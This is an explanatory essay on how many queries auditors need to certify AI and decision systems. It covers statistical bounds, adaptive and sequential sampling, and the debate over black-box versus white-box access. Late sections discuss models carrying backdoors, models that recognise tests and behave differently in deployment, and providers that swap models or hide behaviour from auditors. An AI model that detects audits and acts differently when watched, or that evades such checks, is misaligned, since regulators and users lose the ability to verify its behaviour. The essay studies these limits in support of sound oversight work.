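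The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, but it grows quickly with the number of values per factor. NIST advises testers to keep each factor to fewer than about ten values, so they have to divide a field such as income into a few bands and test values in each, usually at the edges. Kuhn and colleagues recommend taking the edges from the program's specification. An auditor who doesn't have the specification may put the edges in the wrong places and miss, for example, a rule that applies only to incomes between 30,000 and 31,000 euros.

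A covering array can also miss failures that depend on more factors than it was built for. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. On the loan form with six questions, an array that covers every combination of answers to any four questions can miss an illegal quote that appears only with particular answers to the first five. If only one of the 5,760 possible forms produces an illegal quote, the failure depends on all six answers, and only the full set of forms is certain to include it.

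The evidence for this pattern comes from conventional software, and language models may fail differently. In Feng and Stiller's planted-secret experiment, four targets each leaked on only one prompt out of 4,096, the one in which all four prompt components matched. An auditor could number the options in each component from 1 to 8 and test only the 512 prompts whose four numbers add up to a multiple of eight. These prompts cover every combination of options for any three components. But if the numbering is random, they have a one in eight chance of including the leaking prompt, the same as 512 prompts chosen at random.

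### When a known list of candidates still doesn't help

An auditor who knows that a system is one of 1,024 candidates can identify it in ten queries if each query rules out half of those that remain, but she may need as many as 1,023 if each query rules out only one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in the preprint *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn rewards. The training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many policies can earn almost the same reward while behaving differently in rare situations, so the auditor can't identify the policy from a high reward alone.

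In this model, the auditor names a situation and learns exactly how likely the policy is to take each action there. The lower bound requires that the M candidate policies differ enough overall that confusing any two counts as a mistake, and that at most b of them behave differently from the rest in any one situation. After n queries, the auditor has tested for at most nb candidates. If the true policy is not among them, the replies are the same as any of the other candidates would have given, so she can only guess among those. Her chance of identifying the policy is therefore at most (nb + 1)/M.

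Shihab and colleagues construct an example that meets both conditions with b = 1. A starting point leads at random to one of M branches, every action earns the same reward, and each policy behaves unusually on one branch, a different one for each policy. With 1,024 policies, the auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the right policy.

The title's "exponentially" refers to how the number of queries grows with log₂ M, the number of bits needed to identify one of M policies. Identifying one of 1,024 policies takes ten bits, and each further bit doubles the number of queries. The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of branches, and an auditor who queries each branch once has checked them all. The result is therefore less forbidding than the title suggests, although a real system might have far more places where unusual behaviour could occur than anyone could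 query.

An audit can be easy even when there are many candidate policies. Shihab and colleagues also consider a policy that takes one of the shortest routes from corner to corner of an 8 × 8 grid. There are 3,432 such routes, more than three times the number of policies in the example with branches, but 14 queries identify the one the policy takes. The auditor asks which way the policy goes from the starting square, then asks the same question about each square it reaches. This works because each reply rules out many routes at once.

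### Systems with random outputs

Randomness can make a complete check impractical even when there are few inputs. Suppose the lender's system accepts only the 5,760 multiple-choice forms but can give different quotes for the same form. However many legal quotes the auditor sees, there could still be a small chance of an illegal one. The auditor might instead try to show that this chance is at most 1% for every form.

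If a form's probability of producing an illegal quote were above 1%, the chance of n legal quotes in a row would be less than 0.99^n, assuming that the calls are independent. This bound falls below 5% at n = 299. Calling all 5,760 forms 299 times each takes 1,722,240 calls, or about 20 days at one call a second, compared with 96 minutes for a deterministic system. If every quote is legal, she can claim with 95% confidence that every form's probability is at most 1%. She doesn't need extra calls to allow for the number of forms, because even a single form above 1% would have at least a 95% chance of producing an illegal quote in its 299 calls.

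However, very good systems can fail this test. Suppose every form has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an illegal quote on each call, which is 10,000 times lower than the standard allows. In about 82% of audits of 1.7 million calls, the auditor would see at least one illegal quote and could not make her claim.

She could instead list the forms that produced only legal quotes and make the claim for those forms alone, but then 299 calls per form are too few. If 100 forms each had a probability just over 1% of producing an illegal quote, about five of them would end up on the list by luck. To be 95% confident that the list contains no such form, she could divide the 5% risk equally among all 5,760 forms, which allows each an error probability of about one in 115,000. She then needs 1,160 legal quotes in a row from each form on the list. Testing every form that many times takes about 6.7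 million calls, or 77 days.

Small differences in behaviour are harder still to detect. Shihab and colleagues also analyse an auditor who sees one action sampled from the policy per query instead of the exact probabilities. Suppose one of 1,024 situations may have been altered so that the policy takes a certain action there 52% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting this takes on the order of 2.56 million queries, up to a constant factor that their proof leaves unspecified.

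The auditor can avoid repeated calls if the system reports its own probabilities. Feng and Stiller point out that when the only random step is a final draw from a table of possible outputs, the probability of a violation is the sum of the table's entries for outputs that break the rule. If the lender's system returned its table of possible rates, one query per form would be enough, as long as the system drew its quotes from that table. A chatbot is harder because each randomly chosen word affects the words that follow, so the auditor may have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible replies to get an exact answer.

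## The case for random sampling with a stated bound

An auditor who only needs an upper limit on how often violations occur doesn't have to query every input. She can draw n inputs independently from the test distribution and count the violations. If she finds none, she can calculate an upper limit on the violation rate p. The calculation is the same for a form with 5,760 possible inputs, a model with continuous inputs and a chatbot that picks its words partly at random.

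### The bound from a clean sample

Each draw avoids a violation with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability does not depend on the size of the input space except through p, which is 1% whether ten inputs in a thousand are bad or a million in a hundred million. If the system's replies vary between calls, p is an average over replies as well as inputs, so the auditor can still call the system once per draw.

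She then works out how large p could be before a clean sample would become implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true violation rate is above u, fewer than 5% of audits produce a clean sample. An auditor who reports u after a clean sample therefore understates the true rate in at most 5% of audits. Statisticians call u a 95% upper confidence bound.

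The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three. With 100 clean draws, it gives 3%, while the exact formula gives 2.95%. Kaur (2026), in the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983 for samples with no events.

The same formula tells the auditor how many clean draws she needs for a given ceiling on the violation rate:

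| Ceiling on the violation rate | Clean draws for 95% confidence | Clean draws for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Cutting the risk of error fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, takes only about 2.3 times as many draws, while lowering the ceiling on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many. Low failure rates are also harder to tell apart, which Kaur illustrates with a test of 520 prompts. If none produces a harmful reply, the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14. The same result lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3.

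The loan form with the income field has 576,005,760 possible inputs. If 10,000 forms drawn with equal probability produce no illegal quotes, the upper bound on the share of forms that would produce one is 0.03%. That still allows about 172,500 such forms. The bound applies to uniformly drawn forms, and real applicants may fill in the form quite differently.

### Why a cleverer search can't do much better

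After 10,000 clean replies, an auditor who samples at random must still allow for 172,500 bad forms. Without further assumptions about the system, no other method of choosing the same number of queries could lower that figure by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this for audits of document searches in their 2026 preprint, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, extending Feng and Stiller's reasoning about a single hidden violation.

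If a violation is placed at random among N possible inputs, T queries find it with probability at most T/N. With m such violations, the probability of finding at least one is at most mT/N. An auditor who always passes a system with no violations, and accepts at most a 5% risk of passing a system with m violations, therefore needs at least 0.95 × N/m queries.

Any audit needs at least about 3,170 queries to rule out 172,500 or more bad forms. Random sampling needs 10,000, roughly three times as many, and the ratio stays about the same however large the form is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the lower limit still applies, with slightly different constants, to adaptive and randomised audits, including those that can stop early.

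### When the sample contains violations

An auditor who sees some violations can still put an upper limit on the violation rate, usually with the Clopper-Pearson bound. If she sees k violations in n draws, the bound is the largest rate at which k or fewer violations would occur in at least 5% of such audits.

Suppose she draws 1,000 forms and two produce illegal quotes. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no violations would be 0.67%, of seeing one 3.34%, and of seeing two 8.39%. The chance of seeing two or fewer would therefore be 12.4%, which is too high for her to rule out a rate of 0.5%. At a true rate of 0.7%, that chance falls to 2.9%, so she can rule out that rate. The chance is 5% at a true rate of about 0.63%, which is her upper bound and about three times the 0.2% she observed.

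When the sample contains no violations, the method gives the same formula as for a clean sample. As the number of violations rises, the bound gets closer, in proportion, to the observed rate. In a sample of 10,000, one violation gives a bound of 0.047%, nearly five times the observed rate, while ten give a bound of 0.17%, 1.7 times that rate. An auditor testing against a ceiling can therefore allow a few violations if she plans a larger sample from the start. For a ceiling of 1%, she needs 299 draws if she allows no violations, 473 if she allows one and 628 if she allows two.

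### Why a gap between groups costs more to measure

To check a fairness rule such as statistical parity, the auditor must estimate two approval rates, which may be far from zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the rates are. If each reply counts as 0 or 1, the average of n independent replies differs from the true rate by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²).

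To estimate a gap to within 0.05, the auditor can estimate each group's rate to within 0.025 and allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of error. This requires at least ln(80)/(2 × 0.025²), or 3,506, queries per group. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two averages reduces this to 1,476 per group, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be off by the maximum in opposite directions. By comparison, 59 clean draws are enough to show that a violation rate is below 5%.

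The number of queries also rises faster with precision for a gap estimate than for a ceiling on a violation rate. Estimating a gap to within an error e takes a number of queries that grows as 1/e², so reducing e from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the earlier figure of 3,506 queries per group to 87,641. The number needed to put a ceiling p on a violation rate grows only as 1/p.

The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how much the replies vary by chance. If a group's approval rate is 50%, each reply is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the average of n replies typically misses the true rate by about 0.5/√n. Halving that error takes four times as many queries. When violations occur at a low rate p, nearly all replies are the same, so the typical error is only about √(p/n). The auditor needs this error to be no larger than about p, which takes about 1/p queries.

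### Dividing the sample between groups

An auditor can often save queries by deciding in advance how many to send to each part of the domain, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose there are two groups of applicants, one of which makes up 5% of the total, and she needs 1,476 applicants from each. She would need about 29,500 queries if she drew applicants at random, but 2,952 if she sampled each group separately.

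Stratifying helps less when the auditor wants to bound an overall violation rate. Suppose half the forms have a violation rate of 2% and the other half have none. A simple random sample of 100 forms has a 36.6% chance of containing no violations, and drawing 50 forms from each half only lowers that chance to 36.4%. If each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of all forms, the bound from a clean sample remains valid but barely improves.

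She gains more if she knows by some other means that part of the domain has no violations. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider lawyers who use a search tool to find relevant documents and then read everything it returns. Any relevant document they have missed must be among those the tool left out, so they can draw their whole audit sample from there. If the tool left out 20% of the collection and a random sample of 1,000 of those documents contains nothing relevant, the bound on missed relevant documents is 0.3% of the left-out part, or 0.06% of the whole collection.

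However, the auditor can't assume that a part of the domain is safe. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the documents the tool returned place no limit on how many relevant ones it left out. Similarly, if a lender's auditor skips forms that make up 1% of the domain, she has to add a full percentage point to her bound, because every one of them might produce an illegal quote.

### Choosing the most informative queries

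An auditor might also use earlier replies to choose the most informative next query. Hartmann and colleagues designed a method called BAFA that does this to estimate how much better a language model performs for one group than for another. They measure performance as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a toxic comment, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, such as a harmless comment. The auditor calculates this chance for each group and takes the difference.

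BAFA starts with a small, balanced set of queries to the audited model. It then trains two much smaller language models to give scores close to those received so far, while one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The midpoint between their two gaps is the current estimate. BAFA next queries the audited model on the texts where the two smaller models disagree most, retrains both smaller models and repeats.

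Hartmann and colleagues tested this on two pools of about 50,000 texts and counted the queries needed to bring the average error below 0.02. For a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, BAFA needed 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The savings were smaller when they allowed an average error of 0.05. BAFA then needed 80 queries instead of 452 for the hate-speech classifier, and 148 instead of 212 for GPT-4.1-mini.

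These savings are based on average error over 20 runs and don't guarantee the accuracy of a single audit. The range between the two imitating models contained the true gap in at least 95% of rounds for the hate-speech classifier, but in only 33% to 37% for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and the small imitating models, and warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. The true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were also only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself. BAFA is more convincing for getting a good estimate quickly than for certifying that a gap is below some limit.

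*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, a preprint by Ajarra and Basu (2026), does prove a guarantee for queries chosen this way. Their auditor learns a simple function that compares the system's treatment of different groups, without reconstructing the whole system. If an honest owner answers the queries, the number needed grows no faster than 1/e, compared with 1/e² for Hoeffding's inequality. But the number also grows with the complexity of the comparisons the auditor has to allow for, so she needs to know what class of models the system belongs to.

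### Stopping early without inflating the error

With an ordinary statistical test, checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they look conclusive raises the risk of error. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. Each of the three plans given earlier is valid on its own: 299 draws with no violations, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each would pass a system with a violation rate of exactly 1% in just under 5% of audits.

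Suppose the auditor starts with 299 draws, extends the sample to 473 if she sees a violation, and extends it again to 628 if she still can't pass the system. The system then has three chances to pass, so one with a violation rate of exactly 1% passes about 9.3% of the time.

The preprint *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a similar result from 10,000 simulated experiments with a fair coin. An analyst who tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, with a 5% risk of error each time, wrongly declared the coin biased in 16.5% of experiments. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in the preprint *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an analyst who keeps checking after every new observation indefinitely is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

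Anytime-valid methods keep the risk of error at or below 5% however often the auditor checks and whenever she stops. One way to understand them is as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor starts with one imaginary euro and bets against the claim that the violation rate is at least 1%. Each clean reply multiplies her money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.1. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

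0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1.

If the rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, and if it is higher, she loses money on average. If she could reach 20 euros in more than 5% of such games, she could stop whenever she got there and finish with more than her starting one euro on average, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. Her chance of ever reaching 20 euros when the rate is 1% or higher is therefore at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If she does reach 20, she can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians call her running total an e-process.

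With these bets, she needs 332 clean replies to reach 20 euros, or 587 queries in total if one reply is a violation. The fixed plans required 299 and 473, so she needs 33 more queries in the first case and 114 more in the second to be able to continue after a violation. She could instead bet everything on seeing no violations, which would multiply her money by 1/0.99 after each clean reply and lose it all at the first violation. She would then reach 20 euros after exactly 299 clean replies, so the ordinary clean-sample test is the same game played with the riskiest bets. In the coin simulations in *Bayes with No Shame*, an e-process wrongly rejected the fair coin in 3.1% of experiments.

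Stopping early can save many queries when the answer is clear. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The rule allowed a gap of 0.05 between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. For two networks with gaps of about 0.17, the sequential audit needed 191 and 215 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for the comparison test, and was right in all 20 runs. For two networks with gaps of about 0.09, the average rose to about 2,400 queries, and the audit reached the right verdict in 70% to 75% of runs and no verdict in the rest.

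Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared positive predictions only among people who actually earned more than $50,000. On one data set, the two networks had gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, just over the limit. The sequential audit found the violation in only 20% and 30% of runs and was otherwise inconclusive, whereas a test using all 3,362 available people was right every time. Their stopping thresholds also come from a classical test for a simpler problem, and they don't claim that the thresholds guarantee a stated error rate. The savings therefore support stopping early in general, but they don't show how many queries a strictly anytime-valid audit would need.

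### Are adaptively chosen queries still a random sample?

An auditor who uses earlier replies to choose her next query may no longer have a random sample, and she can't simply put the number of queries into the clean-sample formula. If she sends most of her queries to forms that seem suspicious, she can't learn much about forms in general from the share of violations among them. But she can still draw valid conclusions if she accounts for how she chose her queries.

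One solution is to choose each query partly at random and weight the result to correct for its selection probability. Suppose 10% of forms look suspicious, and the auditor sends half her queries to random forms from that group and half to random forms from the rest. This over-represents suspicious forms by a factor of five, so she counts a violation among them as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and a violation elsewhere as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average then equals the overall violation rate in expectation. She can change the proportions before each query based on earlier results, as long as every form keeps some chance of selection.

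The auditor can combine this with the betting method by fixing each stake before she sees the reply. The preprint *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies such bets to audits of mislabelled data. It tests every candidate value of the quantity being measured and keeps those the bets have not yet rejected, which gives a range that is valid throughout the audit.

Sampling suspicious forms more heavily gives a weaker overall bound if the auditor finds no violations. Suppose she sends 5,000 queries to the suspicious 10% of forms and 5,000 to the other 90%, and all are clean. In the worst case, all the violations are in the larger part, where her sample only shows that the rate is below 0.06%. The bound for all forms is 0.9 times this, or about 0.054%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 simple random draws.

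An auditor who wants complete freedom to choose what to query has to test a different claim. Zhou and colleagues accept that arbitrary choices cannot establish a system's average performance, so their auditor tests whether the system meets a minimum standard on every sizeable group of inputs. Before each query, she picks a group on which she suspects the system falls short, draws an input from it at random and bets that the system will do badly. If the system meets the standard on every group, no way of choosing groups gives her a winning strategy.

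In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues made a simulated system worse at chemistry questions. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. In another, they audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of facts. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weakest categories without being told what the categories were.

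Passing this kind of audit is harder to interpret, because the auditor may just have been bad at finding weaknesses. In the experiments, less effective auditors frequently passed systems that had weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the system is sound in every sizeable group only if the auditor would eventually find any weak group that exists, and even then only as the query budget grows without limit.

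The simplest solution is to keep the search for violations separate from the sample used to calculate the bound. The auditor could spend 2,000 of her 10,000 queries looking for violations in any way she likes, then draw the other 8,000 at random and calculate the bound from those alone. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend a similar separation, in which the auditor uses one set of labels to develop the system and a fresh set to certify it. If the 2,000 targeted queries reveal a fault, the lender can fix it before the random draws begin. If all 8,000 random draws then show no violations, the bound is 0.037%, compared with 0.03% if she had drawn all 10,000 at random.

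## The case that queries alone are not enough

A random sample of queries can show that a system rarely breaks a rule on inputs like those in the sample, but it reveals little about failures too rare to appear in it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to see more than a system's replies. They favour white-box access, which lets an auditor read the model's weights, watch its internal states as it runs and train it further. They also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

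When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on queries, with some documentation. Some companies had lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

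### What an auditor can learn from the inside

Because a model accepts far too many inputs to check them all, an auditor with only queries has to guess which ones matter. According to Casper and colleagues, such audits have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss. These include backdoors, which are hidden responses to particular inputs, and failures caused by prompts that get around a model's safety training. An auditor can avoid guessing by drawing inputs at random, but a random sample is unlikely to contain one that triggers such a failure.

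An auditor with the weights can search for mistakes more efficiently than one who can only send queries. Suppose she wants to know which small changes to a 784-pixel image would push a classifier towards a mistake. With the weights, she can calculate the effect of every pixel at once. Without them, if the system returns numerical scores, she could change one pixel at a time and compare each score with the original, which takes 785 queries. With 10,000 queries, she could repeat this for only 12 images.

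The advantage is smaller for language models, because text can't change by tiny amounts as a pixel can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective ways to make language models misbehave. They also report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models, whose weights anyone can read. Part of the case for internal access is that it reveals different failures, since searches that use the weights often find strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to try.

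Internal access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. With queries alone, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. With access to its internal states, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its replies to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still find the information.

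Nobody can yet examine a large model thoroughly enough to rule out failures in general. Gross and colleagues' proofs, for example, covered only very small networks, and Casper and colleagues say that doing the same for large models is an open challenge.

Some risks appear only when someone modifies the model. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can restore abilities that safety training had suppressed. An auditor who can train the model can test for this. The result matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers train the model.

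Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could run the auditor's tests on its own servers without handing over the weights, or let the auditor work at its offices. They compare the second option to the inspection of nuclear facilities, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

### Auditing outcomes

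Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, disagreed with Casper and colleagues in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She writes that she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated real people. In her view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find the cause. An auditor paid to do both might look only for problems she could fix. O'Neil isn't concerned with how a system reasons, as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

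Historical data works well for the kind of harm O'Neil describes, in which a system treats one group worse than another. Such a pattern shows up across many people's records, and those records come from actual use. But if one applicant in a million receives an illegal quote, there is about a 90% chance that the records of 100,000 applicants contain none. A system that hasn't launched has no records of use. The two sides disagree partly because O'Neil is mostly concerned with how a system treats groups of people, while many of Casper and colleagues' examples are rare failures.

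Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between these two. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. Whether an auditor needs more depends on the hypothesis she is testing. They doubt that she needs more to audit hiring software for bias under New York City's law, provided she knows which applicants to test. The law concerns the rates at which the software selects people from different groups, which she can estimate by sampling. Audits of privacy may require more knowledge of the model.

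The choice of hypothesis determines who has to prove what. A lender gains by giving the auditor as little evidence as possible if she presumes that it complies with the law, but has a reason to help her if she presumes that it doesn't. Cen and Alur point out that the New York law calls for "statistically significant" results without saying which presumption applies. A significant result can only reject a presumption, so an auditor who presumes compliance can never get one in an employer's favour.

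Suppose the auditor of the loan form presumes that the lender breaks the law. If the rule is that at most 0.1% of quotes may be illegal, 2,995 random queries with no violations are enough to reject that presumption with 95% confidence. If the rule is that no form may ever produce an illegal quote, she has to query all 5,760 forms. With the income field added, she can't query every form and needs another kind of evidence, such as the lender's code. If the code's last step before every reply is to lower any quote above the cap to the cap, no form can produce an illegal quote. She would still have to confirm that the lender runs this code.

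Auditors with more than query access sometimes find problems that nobody would have thought to test for. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's ranking system, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify or abandon that weighting.

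### Violations that depend on a hidden condition

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava studies systems that behave unsafely only under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose developer tested it on a data set with very little snow. A driver in a snowy region would meet snow on nearly every trip.

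Suppose the system breaks the rule exactly when the condition holds, which is for a fraction e of test inputs and a fraction d of users' inputs. If the auditor draws m test inputs at random, the probability that none of them meet the condition is (1 − e)^m. If none do, the system's replies are the same as those of a completely safe system, so she has to report the same estimate for both.

The risk in use is zero for the safe system and d for the other one. If d is 20% and she reports zero, she is right about the safe system and 20 percentage points off about the other. If she reports 10%, she is 10 points off about both. Whatever she reports, the two errors add up to at least 20 points, so for at least one of the systems her average error is at least 10 points multiplied by the chance of missing the condition. With 10,000 queries, this gives:

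| Share of test inputs that meet the condition (e) | Chance that 10,000 queries all miss it | Minimum average error for the harder of the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | under 0.001 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 3.7 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 9.0 points |
| 1 in a million | 99.0% | 9.9 points |

Srivastava's theorem gives errors half as large as these because his proof uses a looser argument. When a system's violations vary in seriousness, he also multiplies the result by the difference in average harm between inputs that meet the condition and those that don't.

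A sample with no violations would still give the auditor a correct bound in the last three rows. She could truthfully report that at most 0.03% of test inputs produce violations, even though one in five user requests produces one.

### Choosing the queries or looking inside

An auditor could try to find the condition by choosing her inputs instead of drawing them from the test distribution. Srivastava considers a condition scattered so evenly over the input space that every new query has the same chance e of meeting it, however the auditor chooses. With m queries, her chance of finding it is at most m × e, much like the B/N limit for a single hidden violation.

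But this theorem guarantees only a tiny error. With e at one in 100,000 and 10,000 queries, the guaranteed error is just 0.0002 percentage points. If the condition is scattered evenly, users on average meet it at the rate e too, so the violation rate in use is also tiny. The risk in use is high only if users meet the condition much more often than the auditor can. Cryptographic work shows this is possible in principle, because under standard but unproven assumptions, querying can't feasibly find some hidden behaviours.

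Srivastava also analyses an auditor who uses a probe, a program that reads the model's internal states and predicts whether the condition holds. He calculates that the number of inputs she needs to estimate the risk in use to a given accuracy doesn't depend on how rare the condition is in testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition holds, she needs about 61,700 inputs from users, and as many from testing, to be within five percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence.

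This comparison is misleading because the auditor with the probe gets a random sample of users' inputs and the black-box auditor doesn't. If the black-box auditor had that sample, she could submit the inputs and count the violations, and by Hoeffding's inequality 738 queries would be enough for the same accuracy. The advantage in this result therefore comes from the sample, not from looking inside the model.

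Srivastava's formula for correcting the probe's errors is also mistaken. If 20% of users' inputs meet the condition, the formula's risk estimate converges to about 11%, even if the auditor has unlimited users' inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that internal access solves the problem. Internal access could still help an auditor who doesn't have users' inputs, by giving her clues about the condition.

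### When the system recognises a test

The hidden condition could be whether a query comes from an auditor or a customer. If the system can always distinguish them, e is zero, and no number of audit queries will show how it treats customers. Even an exhaustive check fails, because an auditor could submit all 5,760 loan forms and see only the quotes that the system gives to auditors.

Queries become useful again if the system sometimes mistakes a test query for a real customer's. Suppose it does this for one test query in 200. The auditor then needs 598 queries for a 95% chance that at least one is treated like a customer's. If 20% of customers receive an illegal quote, only one test query in 1,000 will produce one, and she needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. If the system never recognised test queries, 14 would be enough, so making them harder to recognise can help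 far more than sending extra ones.

Srivastava cites research from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that language models can tell whether they are being tested or used. His theorems describe what would follow if a model did this and behaved differently as a result. He cautions that they don't imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions on their behavior.

A system's owner can also make its audited replies differ from its behaviour in practice, by answering the auditor with a different system from the one that serves customers. Cen and Alur argue that AI systems suit black-box audits better than human decision-makers do, because people can hide their real preferences from an auditor, whereas an AI system's replies are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds only if the owner uses the same system for both, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation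 among the problems for future work.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve a model. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, then deleted the ads those searches would find, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

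### Answers that have to hold for every possible model

An owner may also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards. In 2022, Yan and Zhang proposed manipulation-proofness, a standard for audits that would survive such a change. Godinot and colleagues adopt their framework. The owner first declares a family of models, such as decision trees, and the auditor queries one member of it. The owner may later switch to any other member that gives the same answers to her queries. If the new model gave different answers, she could detect the switch by repeating her queries.

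An audit is manipulation-proof if the property the auditor is measuring has nearly the same value for every model in the family that fits the answers. Suppose the property is the gap between two groups' approval rates, and the lender has declared that it approves everyone whose income is at or above some cut-off. The auditor can find the cut-off exactly in 17 queries by bisection. Every model that fits the answers then makes the same decisions, so switching between them can't change the gap.

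Now suppose the lender may use any model. There are 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, and the auditor queries 100 from each group. The lender approves half of each sample, so the auditor estimates a gap of zero. The lender's next model could keep those decisions and treat the other 400 applicants in each group in any way. Each group's approval rate could then be anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the gap could be as large as 80 percentage points.

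Choosing the applicants more carefully wouldn't help, because the answer for one applicant places no limit on the answers for the others. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a family of models can produce every possible pattern of decisions, even with a limited share of errors, no way of choosing queries gives better protection than random sampling. They also tested common model types for tabular data and found that the more flexible ones were harder to audit in this way.

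An auditor can still use a random sample to estimate the gap for the model she queried, but she can't extend that estimate to the next model.

Smaller model families leave more room to improve the choice of queries. Yan and Zhang designed a method that uses the declared family to choose better queries, but according to Godinot and colleagues, Yan and Zhang tested it only on simple linear models and small data sets. The method requires the auditor to train many copies of the model to decide what to ask, which is impractical for large models. Yan and Zhang also proved that finding the minimum number of queries needed is computationally intractable.

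### How much can change after a passed audit

In an August 2026 preprint, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large a gap an owner could create after passing an audit. They assume that it can use any model that agrees with the audited answers. Let M be the number of decisions it would have to reverse to make the gap as large as possible, B the number of queries and s the size of the larger group. They prove that the gap can grow by at least

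(M − B)/s,

or zero if B is larger than M.

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each group, and the lender approves half of each. To create the largest possible gap, it would approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other. That means reversing 2,500 decisions in each group, so M is 5,000. After an audit of 1,000 applicants, the gap could still grow by at least 80 percentage points. Each further query lowers this bound by 0.02 points, so it falls to five points only after 4,750 queries in total.

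An auditor who tries to reach this bound must spend every query on decisions that the lender might want to reverse, which makes her sample unrepresentative. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor who samples equal numbers from each group and whose sample must show a gap within a stated tolerance of the current one. With a tolerance of five points, the bound after 1,000 queries rises to 89.5 points.

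The auditor's position is worse than the simpler formula suggests. Verma and colleagues state that their bound is exact when the groups are equal in size, but they count only changes that favour one particular group. The lender in this example could favour either group, so the auditor has to guard against both possibilities. With 1,000 queries, the best she can do is divide them evenly between the two, which still allows a gap of 90 points. To keep the gap to five points, she needs 9,500 queries, or 95% of all applicants.

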